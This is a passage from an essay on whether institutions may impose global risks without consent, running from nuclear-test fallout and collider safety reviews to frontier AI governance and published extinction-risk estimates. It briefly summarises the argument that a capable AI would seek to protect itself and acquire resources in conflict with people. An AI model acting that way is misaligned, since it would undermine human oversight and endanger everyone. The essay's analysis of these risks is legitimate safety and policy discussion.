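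Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, showed that even a perfectly clean bomb would produce carbon-14. By his estimate, the carbon-14 from a one-megaton explosion would claim about 6,600 victims, and the other fallout from an ordinary bomb would raise the total to about 10,000. He went beyond the article's propaganda purpose by concluding that Soviet tests were as indefensible as American ones.

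Teller and the physicist Albert Latter answered such calculations by comparing fallout with everyday risks. They wrote that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking a cigarette every two months, and that it might have no effect or even do some good. The comparison was reasonable for any one person, whose risk was tiny even by Sakharov's figures, but it left out how many people would die in total.

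Sakharov also answered a common defense of testing, that cosmic rays give people a larger dose than the tests. He said that the tests still add victims, and that two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's deaths but this did not make war normal. Kent later made much the same objection to the asteroid test for colliders.

The other comparison was with cars, another technological advance that kills people. Sakharov thought cars differed because they raise living standards and because accidents result from the carelessness of individuals, whom the law can punish. Deaths from a test are an inevitable result of the explosion, and "the crime cannot be punished" because nobody can prove that radiation caused any one death. He was too generous to cars, since some careful drivers also kill people. But he was right that drivers share the benefits of driving with most of the people they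 endanger, as Hansson's theory of fair exchange requires. The victims of testing included people in neutral countries and future generations.

A defender of testing could reply that the bombs prevented a third world war and so benefited the neutral countries too. If that were true, a farmer in India might have gained more from the tests than she lost. But the governments making this claim were the ones doing the testing, and the Indian government didn't accept it.

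In April 1954, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called on the nuclear powers to suspend their tests while they negotiated. He remarked that Asia and its peoples always seemed to be closest to the tests and their consequences. Albert Schweitzer, a theologian and doctor who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, broadcast appeals against testing from Oslo in 1957 and 1958. He described the dangers of radiation at length and also asked who had given these countries the right, in peacetime, to test weapons that put the whole world at risk.

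Schweitzer's question didn't depend on whether Sakharov's or Teller's figures were better. Even if Teller was right about the size of the risk, a neutral country could still ask why it should have to take his word for it. In practice, campaigners both warned of deaths and questioned whether anyone had the right to impose the risk, and the estimates of deaths probably persuaded more people to care about that right.

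### The islanders, the fishermen and the courts

The campaign against testing had grown out of Castle Bravo, an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers had badly underestimated its yield. A few hours before the test, the forecast showed the wind would carry fallout directly over three inhabited or recently inhabited atolls. Makhijani (2022), in *US tests in the Marshall Islands*, describes how the military went ahead without warning residents and didn't evacuate them immediately afterwards. The physicians' group IPPNW (2024) points out that governments carried out most such tests in colonies, former colonies or the territories of ethnic minorities, often without telling residents about the effects.

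The fallout also covered the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 men on board fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. The accident mobilized the public more than the previous nine years of invisible worldwide fallout had.

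The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory, so the islanders could petition the UN Trusteeship Council. In April 1954 they asked it to have the tests stopped at once. If the tests were absolutely necessary, they asked for safety measures, including moving people out of danger first, and payment for lost land and possessions. The Council refused the first request and accepted the second. It left the United States to decide whether more tests were necessary and recommended precautions if they were. Half of the Council's members themselves governed trust territories. American testing in the islands continued until 1958.

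The islanders, who were at greatest risk, were heard by an international body that could in principle refuse permission, but it treated their objection to the tests as a request for better safety. This was more than Brookhaven or CERN offered anyone, but much less than the islanders had asked for.

Pauling tried to speak for people everywhere. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries urged an international agreement to stop testing. That spring, he and other opponents, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, sued the US secretary of defense and the members of the Atomic Energy Commission to stop the tests. The courts dismissed the case, partly because the plaintiffs claimed no injury that set them apart from everyone else exposed to the fallout.

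The rule makes sense for ordinary political complaints, since otherwise anyone who disliked a law could take it to court. For global risks it has the perverse effect that villagers can sue a factory for polluting their village, but nobody can sue a government for exposing all of humanity, because the harm is not particular to anyone.

### The 1963 treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. In 1961 and 1962, the two countries set off 176 explosions totalling 264 megatons, 60% of the yield of all atmospheric tests. The largest was a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons, which would harm half a million people by Sakharov's estimate of 10,000 victims per megaton.

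Sakharov told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some of these tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like Sakharov. He held that scientists should design the weapons and leave decisions about them to the government.

Negotiators for a complete ban disagreed mainly about inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites, and the two sides could not agree on how many visits to allow each year. But either side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere without inspectors. In 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, and in 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, repeated the offer. Khrushchev rejected it both times. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides in October 1962, Sakharov urged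 his government to accept a ban everywhere except underground, and this time it agreed.

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that carries it out. The treaty therefore came close to recognizing that a state may not expose outsiders to fallout, although it left states free to contaminate their own territory and put their own citizens at risk.

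Kennedy had himself ordered tests the year before he presented the treaty to Americans. In presenting it, he granted that the number of future children with cancer from fallout might seem statistically small next to natural hazards. "But this is not a natural health hazard", he said, and he added that even one lost life should concern everyone. Sakharov had answered the comparison with cosmic rays in much the same way.

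### France, China and the World Court

France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, adding 31 megatons. After Algeria became independent, France moved its tests to French Polynesia, where fallout may have exposed as many as 110,000 people to more radiation than the level assumed to be safe, according to *Authorities concealed fallout from atomic bombs*, an NTNU press release.

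Winds carried the debris much further. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* (Drozdovitch, de Vathaire and Bouville, 2021) compared French Polynesia with other places using measurements of radioactivity in air and cow's milk from Oceania, South America and Africa. In 1973, Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France over the tests.

That May, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. Australia claimed that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. This was the argument from consent, applied to a state instead of an individual. France refused to take part in the case, but it made the argument from de minimis risk, saying that the fallout reaching Australia was small enough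 to ignore.

In June 1973 the court told France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while it considered the case. France tested that summer and again in 1974. By then French officials had announced that testing would move underground after the 1974 series. In December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these announcements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide.

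The World Court therefore never ruled on whether a state may expose another country to a tiny risk without permission. If it had accepted Australia's argument in full, every country would have had a veto over any foreign project that scattered even traces of radiation onto its territory. The court could have avoided this by setting a threshold, but it would then have had to justify the level it chose. Australia was also in an awkward position to argue for consent, because in the 1950s its government had let Britain explode atomic bombs on Aboriginal land.

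### What ended the tests

No testing government ever asked for consent or stopped because somebody had refused it. Scientific evidence had more influence. UNEP credits UNSCEAR's first report, published in 1958, with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. But the large burst of testing in 1961 and 1962 came after that report and the papers by Sakharov and Pauling, so knowing the likely death toll was not enough to make governments stop.

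Public pressure probably mattered more. Mothers in St Louis gave their children's baby teeth to scientists, who measured the radioactive strontium in them. This helped parents picture fallout as a danger to particular children. Von Hippel credits worldwide protests and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis with helping to end atmospheric testing. Protest explains why governments moved their tests underground, even though underground tests are more expensive and make it harder to explode very large bombs.

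But governments accepted only a change that let them keep developing weapons. Of the 2,069 tests that Casey-Maslen and Østern count, three-quarters took place underground. France ignored the World Court's order and its neighbours' protests until it was ready to test underground, and then tested there until 1996. The campaign for a complete ban made the same moral arguments and had many of the same supporters, yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open for signature until that year, and it has never entered into force.

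Most plausibly, public pressure gave governments a reason to stop exposing the world to fallout, and underground testing let them stop without giving up testing. This suggests that objections alone may not restrain an institution, and that objectors should also look for a safer way for it to do the same thing. Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals applies here, since the countries that asked only for a yes or no to testing failed, while the proposal to move it underground succeeded.

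### Who received compensation

Governments took decades to start compensating most victims, and almost everyone they paid had lived or worked near the tests. In 1986 the United States set up a $150 million fund for the Marshall Islands to settle all claims. A tribunal there later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which the fund could not pay.

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site and later developed certain cancers. They had to show where they had lived and what illness they had, but not that fallout had caused it. This avoided the problem Sakharov had identified, that nobody can prove what caused a particular cancer. The programme lapsed in June 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it, raised the payment to $100,000 and extended it to people in New Mexico who had lived downwind of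 the 1945 Trinity test.

France created its compensation scheme in 2010. Only 2 of the 1,026 successful claims have come from Algerians, and Casey-Maslen and Østern blame bureaucracy, language barriers and the difficulty of finding the required evidence. They conclude that the testing states' schemes do more to limit liability than to help victims, and that no nuclear-armed state has formally apologized.

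None of these payments compensates people for risk, since those who were exposed but stayed healthy receive nothing. The schemes also leave out the rest of the world. If two million people eventually die of cancer from the tests, most of them will have lived far from any test site, and nobody will be able to identify them. At $10 million per statistical life, their deaths would be valued at $20 trillion. Paying everyone in advance for their small risk would have avoided the need to identify victims, but no testing government tried it.

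### The call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Defense Department, tests American nuclear weapons, and does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people took the announcement to mean explosive tests, others thought it concerned missiles, and senior officials did not clear up the confusion. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported a year later that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

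The United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada in 2026 using conventional explosives. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that it was meant to help detect small nuclear tests hidden in underground cavities. American officials accuse China of carrying out such tests, which China denies. Only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device since the 1990s.

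A return to testing would probably not bring back worldwide fallout, because the 1963 treaty still prohibits tests in the atmosphere. Underground explosions sometimes leak, however. In 1970, an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud over several states. The larger danger is that other nations would follow. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected them to resume full tests if the United States did, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Any party to the 1963 treaty may also leave it on three months' notice, without the agreement of the countries downwind, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

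## Public laboratories and private companies

Governments are public bodies, yet their nuclear weapons tests exposed the whole world to fallout. Many people still think a public body has a better claim to take such a risk than a company does. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity's future in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone alive, while explaining why he was about to join a company that builds advanced AI.

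If Carlsmith is right to single out private companies, public institutions must have something companies lack. CERN and Brookhaven, which both had public mandates, show what such a mandate contains.

### How CERN's members control it

A group of states created CERN by treaty. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits it to "pure scientific and fundamental" research on nuclear matters, bars it from military work, and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A council of delegates from the member states governs it. A new accelerator programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all members, and the budget needs two-thirds of those voting. The Council also appoints the Director-General for a fixed term and can dismiss them by a two-thirds majority.

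Each CERN member state has one vote, whatever it pays. According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, Germany owes 252 million Swiss francs for 2026 and Estonia about 2 million. In an ordinary company, votes go with shares, so whoever puts in the most money has the most power.

An Estonian taxpayer has a weak but traceable influence on CERN. She helps elect a parliament, the government that depends on it sends delegates to Geneva, and the delegates vote on the budget and can remove the director-general. She can also read what the physicists publish. A private company's customers and neighbours have no comparable influence or access.

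### Where the mandate stopped

The CERN Council approved the LHC in 1994. The physicists' safety report reached its delegates in June 2008. CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008) records that they "took note" of the conclusion that there was no basis for concern. They did not vote on the report, though in the same two days they voted on the next year's draft budget, the pension fund's investments and the rules on staff working hours.

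The conclusion came from five scientists whom the Council's president had asked for an "independent opinion", according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. All five sat on that committee, which advises the Council, and at the same meeting the Council extended the terms of two of them. They were independent of the people who wrote the safety report, but hardly of CERN. The Director-General had commissioned that report himself, and CERN announced that it now met every safety requirement.

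The states left the laboratory to decide whether to rely on the scientists' finding of no danger, and whether to ask somebody outside CERN first. A delegate might say that this finding left nothing to vote on, which is fair if the scientists were certainly right.

Countries outside CERN had even less influence. Its 25 members today have roughly 530 million inhabitants, about one person in fifteen worldwide. India is an associate member and pays more than each of eleven full members, but associates have no vote. A country that wants to join needs the agreement of every existing member. The treaty does not mention people in other countries whom CERN's work might endanger.

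Some people went to court over the collider, as Johnson describes in an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A Swiss court dismissed a suit against CERN because the laboratory has immunity under its agreements with the states. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. A German plaintiff asked the courts to make Germany use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power, but the country's constitutional court rejected the case in 2010.

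In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the US government had to publish an environmental impact statement before helping to pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor held that the American contribution was too small to give her jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics. But the government that Americans could lobby had no vote at CERN.

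Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the member states want to be able to decide on a larger machine by 2028. That decision would be another chance to ask for a vote on safety. Regardless of the physics, the Council could vote on the safety review alongside the budget, and could first invite countries outside CERN to comment.

### The leak at Brookhaven

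Brookhaven belongs to the US Department of Energy. Congress funds the laboratory, and the secretary of energy answers to an elected president. But a private non-profit corporation, Associated Universities, had run it under contract since 1947.

In January 1997, tests showed that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had leaked from a reactor's fuel pool into the groundwater. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, says some samples contained 32 times the federal limit for drinking water and the pool might have leaked for 12 years. An engineer had proposed monitoring wells in 1994, at a cost of $15,000 to $30,000, but a team of laboratory and department officials ranked other projects higher. The auditors thought the leak posed little threat to the public, but the energy secretary, Federico Peña, dismissed the contractor that May. According to Government Executive's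 *DOE Cancels Lab Contract* (1997), the department had never before ended a contract on its own initiative in such circumstances.

Public accountability worked here, though late. People on Long Island were angry, and a politician who cared about their anger removed the managers over a small danger. The county health department also helped. It had won the right to inspect the laboratory in 1987, and it was pressing the managers to replace or upgrade the pool before anyone knew it leaked.

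None of this carried over to the collider, which started up three years later under a new contractor. The county had no rule about strangelets, and people in Peru, who would also have died if the collider had caused a catastrophe, had no inspectors on Long Island. Johnson adds that by 2016 the department had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

### The case against private decision-makers

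One worry about private companies is that their owners collect the profits if a project succeeds, while everyone bears the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Scientists in public laboratories have a stake too, but they rarely stand to make billions.

Company directors also owe a duty to investors. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must run an ordinary company for the benefit of its stockholders. Judges give them a lot of room to argue that caution benefits stockholders in the long run, so a director who delayed a dangerous product would probably not be held liable. Investors can put more pressure on directors than courts can, by voting them out or refusing to fund the next round.

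Companies also have a reason to keep secrets, since rivals could copy what they publish. An outsider could check the LHC's safety by reading the papers and redoing the calculations, which is how Kent came to criticize the review at Brookhaven. Few companies would publish enough for anyone to do the same with an unreleased product.

Better rules could reduce all three problems, but the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli makes an argument against private power that would still apply. In *The Privatized State* (2020) she starts from Kant's idea that a person is free when she is not subject to another person's mere will. Somebody has to make decisions that fix everyone's rights and burdens, and these decisions respect people's freedom only if they come from a body that the people have authorized, that follows public rules, and that judges on behalf of all of them. A private organization acts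 on its own judgement, even when that judgement is good. So a well-meaning contractor has no standing to decide which poor people get help, even though a public official might have made the same decision.

The legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel reach a similar conclusion. They think an act such as punishment counts as the state's act only if whoever carries it out is ready to defer to the public's view of what the state should do. A company that follows its own strategy is not deferring to the public's view.

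Cordelli writes mainly about governments that hand their work to contractors. Extending her argument to a dangerous experiment seems natural, because a risk to everyone's life is a heavier burden than being refused a benefit. But the argument then also applies to governments, since a farmer in Peru never authorized the US Department of Energy either.

Carlsmith says something close to this in a footnote. He thinks that ideally no single government or multinational project could impose such a risk either, though he is less sure that this is feasible if anyone ever builds AI far more capable than people. His complaint is mostly about any small group having this power over everyone, and only partly about companies.

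### Whether governments are any better

A defender of companies can point out that governments have imposed some of the gravest global risks so far. They accepted the risk of the Trinity test, tested bombs in the atmosphere and built the nuclear arsenals that could still kill billions of people. No firm has done anything comparable, and governments have more means than firms to hide what they do.

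Companies are also open to lawsuits that governments can often avoid. Under American law, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Johnson explains that the main statute giving this consent excludes claims about officials' policy choices and offers only money after the damage, so a judge could not use it to stop an experiment beforehand. A company with an identical collider would have no such protection. American courts rarely forbid something merely because it is dangerous, but they have done so with private firms. *The Black Hole Case* describes a dispute from the 1940s in which a railway asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars in its mine, because landslides might hit the line. The trial judge refused, saying that a deadly landslide would take an unlikely coincidence, but the appeals court overruled him.

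Customers are a weaker check on private companies than regulators are. They can stop buying, but they gain the most from the product, and a farmer in Peru who bears the risk may not be among them. Agencies that are strict about one-in-a-million risks from private firms can fine them or close them down, whereas no authority has that power over a nuclear-armed state.

The comparison between public laboratories and private companies favours companies as long as some government supervises them and would be willing to stop them. This supervision protects people in other countries only indirectly, because an American regulator works for Americans. People in other countries are a little better protected when a government imposes the risk directly. Peru could break off relations with France over fallout from French nuclear tests, and Australia could take France to the World Court, but neither could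 have done the same to a company.

### The same science under different sponsors

Both public and private sponsors have supported research on geoengineering with particles in the upper atmosphere, though the experiments so far have been tiny and physically harmless.

In 2011 SPICE, a British project funded by public research councils, planned to spray water from a tethered balloon a kilometre up. The funders delayed the test so that the researchers could consult more people. The researchers cancelled it the next year, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent.

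SCoPEx was an experiment at Harvard, a private university, and private donors paid for much of the work. The researchers wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure its effects. In 2021 they planned a first flight over northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

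Make Sunsets, an American start-up, skipped these steps. In 2022 its founder released balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide without telling the authorities, and the company began selling "cooling credits". In January 2023 the Mexican government said that it would ban such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company moved its launches to the United States, where in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about them.

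Stardust, another start-up, has been more careful and is much better funded. It raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop reflective particles, but had not then revealed what they were made of. It says it would use them only at the request of governments, which it hopes will be its customers. A government would still be choosing among options designed by a company with something to sell, and other countries would share the effects.

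Whether an institution was public or private doesn't fully explain how careful it was in these cases. Harvard's project stopped because it had a committee and a partner who could refuse, and SPICE had funders who could. Make Sunsets had no such committee, partner or funder. Public money did make it easier to attach conditions. When ARIA, a British government agency, funded outdoor experiments in 2025, it required the teams to publish environmental assessments and consult local people before they began.

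Some American safeguards on research with dangerous pathogens depend on public funding. In 2011 two laboratories reported that, with money from the US National Institutes of Health, they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about half of the people known to have caught it. After years of argument, the government adopted a framework in 2017 under which the health department reviews certain experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen before it funds them.

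The government chose this route because it can attach conditions to its own grants without a new law from Congress. But if the department says no, the experiment loses only its grant. A privately funded laboratory can skip the review, although separate laws cover anyone who keeps certain listed pathogens. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the mice in one experiment. Federal officials asked why nobody had told them. The university answered that local bodies had approved the work, that the original strain killed even more mice, and that no federal grant had paid for the experiment itself.

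An escaped virus would spread the same way whoever had funded the research. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for the most dangerous work of this type and ordered a new policy. He also told officials to find a way to cover research without federal funding, and to propose legislation where they lacked the authority. If the review exists to protect the public, leaving out research without federal funding is hard to defend.

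### Companies with public purposes

Some companies have tried to build public duties into their charters. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. On paper, that includes people anywhere in the world. But only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

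Anthropic goes further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a majority of the board, a power the company phased in over several years. This resembles the proposal for trustees who speak for future generations. But nobody outside the company can appoint or remove a trustee. Anthropic chose the first trustees, the trustees choose their successors, and a large enough majority of the stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

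OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a business that the non-profit controlled. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. A dismissed Director-General of CERN would find it harder to return, because the member states fund the laboratory.

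After a reorganization in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, obtained a commitment that on safety the directors will consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' finances. This gives elected officials in two American states some influence over the company, but no board seat is reserved for a representative of humanity as a whole.

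These structures can do some good by giving a director who wants to delay a product a legal reason to cite and by letting a trustee ask awkward questions. They address the worries about profit and the duty to investors, but not Cordelli's objection, since the people in charge still authorize themselves.

### Shared projects and licensed inspectors

Other proposals would involve governments. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that government should license private organizations to set standards for AI developers and certify those who meet them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those who did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by users who misuse their systems. Several certifiers would compete, and government could revoke the licence of any that was too lax.

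Ball's reason is practical, since he expects a single regulator to adapt too slowly. His scheme would give the inspectors some public authority, which no company charter does. But a developer that dislikes the standards could stay out, and victims of misuse would lose a legal claim they might otherwise have had. Companies would also still decide whether to build a dangerous system.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies work with industry to carry out the largest training runs for new AI models. He expects these runs to cost tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. The partners would start with a pilot project, increase the investment if it went well, bring in the remaining projects, and finally make agreements with rival states. He argues that such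 a project could be more legitimate than one led by a technology company or a single country, as well as safer and harder to misuse.

An allied project would probably be more legitimate, for the same reason that CERN has a better claim than a company with a collider. Several elected governments would have to agree, and each could ask questions that one government might prefer to avoid. But everyone outside the alliance, including the people of China, would face the risk without a vote. Belfield leaves agreements with rival states until last, after the allies have built the project. CERN's treaty at least requires it to publish its results and do no military work, and an alliance formed partly to stay ahead of its rivals would find it hard to promise either.

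## Does the argument carry over to frontier AI?

In Häggström's paper, the taxi driver who offers to jump a lifting bridge represents Sam Altman. He wrote it in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5 model, and he thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint than the driver. The passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new AI model. The driver would risk four lives to save five minutes, while OpenAI might do enormous good but might also kill 8 billion people. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas OpenAI does not ask the people it might harm.

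The last difference is the clearest. If nobody knows the probability, it could be well below the taxi's 1% as well as above it, and the good that AI might do counts in Altman's favour. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the world survived, but as with the Trinity test, its survival doesn't show the choice was right. The comparison also treats one release as the whole risk, but most people who fear extinction from AI are worried about systems that don't exist yet. It makes more sense to compare a collider with the whole effort to build ever more capable AI.

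### Estimates of the risk

The main fear is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Researchers don't yet know how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend, which they call the alignment problem. Häggström summarizes the argument that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people.

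In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team and stayed, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger gave his own estimate, not the company's, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he added that the risk from today's models is low.

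Many other published figures are of similar size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes figures from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives a later figure from Amodei and figures from Elon Musk and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

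| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine learning researcher in a survey by AI Impacts | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome |
| Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Carlsmith | 2025 | at least 10% | The loss of humanity's entire future |
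| Hinton | reported in 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Musk | reported in 2026 | up to 20% | Catastrophe |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | more than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

These people were not all estimating the same thing, since a catastrophe could leave survivors. Researchers also disagree widely. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, and the rest gave a lower chance.

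The collider figures came from nuclear theory and from the survival of the Moon and the stars, so an outsider like Kent could redo the calculations. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence, and the AI figures are personal judgements. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

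Personal judgements can also be biased. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and some readers took Hubinger's post for marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Coxon denies this, and says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that senior people who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear privately. Machine learning researchers outside the companies have less commercial reason to exaggerate the risk, and their typical estimate of 5% is still far from tiny.

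Some people think the risk is remote, or that nobody can measure it. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Another sceptic, Fearon, asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare still became a real danger. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore a danger because it is ill-defined, but it gives no reason to put the unknown probability at 10%.

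A sceptic would have to be very confident to make the risk tiny. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the worried researchers are right about a 10% risk, and no danger otherwise:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.

That risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths and is a thousand times the one in a million that many people treat as negligible. To bring it down to one in a million, she would have to give the researchers a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Prescod-Weinstein may be that sure they are wrong, but someone who says nobody can measure the risk has no grounds for calling it small.

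### What a 10% risk changes

A 10% risk from AI is too large for anyone to call de minimis. At that level, the objection that Kent's arithmetic leads to Pascal's mugging is also unpersuasive, because patients and surgeons routinely weigh 10% chances.

Compensation becomes impossible at a 10% risk of death. In the model where a person with $100,000 needs about 20 cents to accept the risk from RHIC, the same person would need about $6.7 billion to accept a 10% risk.

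The reasons for asking people's consent are stronger for frontier AI, but getting everyone's consent is no easier. Häggström accepts Hansson's case against extending the medical rule to large engineering projects, but still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent". That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says "at present, we have none of this".

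Collective consent is also harder to defend when the risk of death is 10% than when it is one in a billion. Overruling people who object to the smaller risk is a little like making them pay a small tax they voted against, but at 10% it is more like conscripting them. A democracy has no authority to conscript citizens of other countries.

Of these theories, only Hansson's theory of fair exchange could be more favourable to an AI developer than to a collider's operator. A collider offers a farmer in Peru almost nothing, but advanced AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill her. Whether the benefits to her could outweigh a 10% risk depends on how much good one expects from AI.

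### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which she would still let AI development continue. He puts his own at 2%. He argues that humanity faces many other threats to its survival, and that AI might save us from them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records several speakers who reason the same way. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

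At 2%, expected deaths are 160 million. Häggström doesn't give a value for his own parameter, saying only that it is far below the present risk. He puts the burden on developers to show that the danger is small before they release anything, and thinks they have failed to do so.

Faust gambled with his own soul. Aaronson's number is likewise the risk that he himself would accept, and it gives him no authority over someone who would accept only 0.1%. Using the most cautious person's number as the limit would give that person a veto, while using the median would in effect be a vote. At present the companies use their own numbers, which is a reason to worry because *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors should be willing to take gambles even riskier than a few per cent.

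Häggström also warns against applying the 2% to each new model. If Altman thought it acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new model from OpenAI's rivals. With an independent 2% chance of extinction each time, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is

0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.49,

so extinction would be more likely than survival.

Real releases are not independent in this way. If one model is harmless, a slightly better one probably is too, so the true total would be lower. But the danger Häggström describes is real, because a company can honestly believe that each of its decisions is within the limit while the industry goes far beyond it. Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole. Split equally among 35 releases, that is about 1 in 1,750 each, and nobody has the job of dividing it among competing companies.

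### Hundreds of decisions

At Trinity, four men could each have stopped the test half an hour before it began. Frontier AI development may never reach a comparable moment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which safety tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Those earlier decisions may settle whether a model is released before anyone asks the question.

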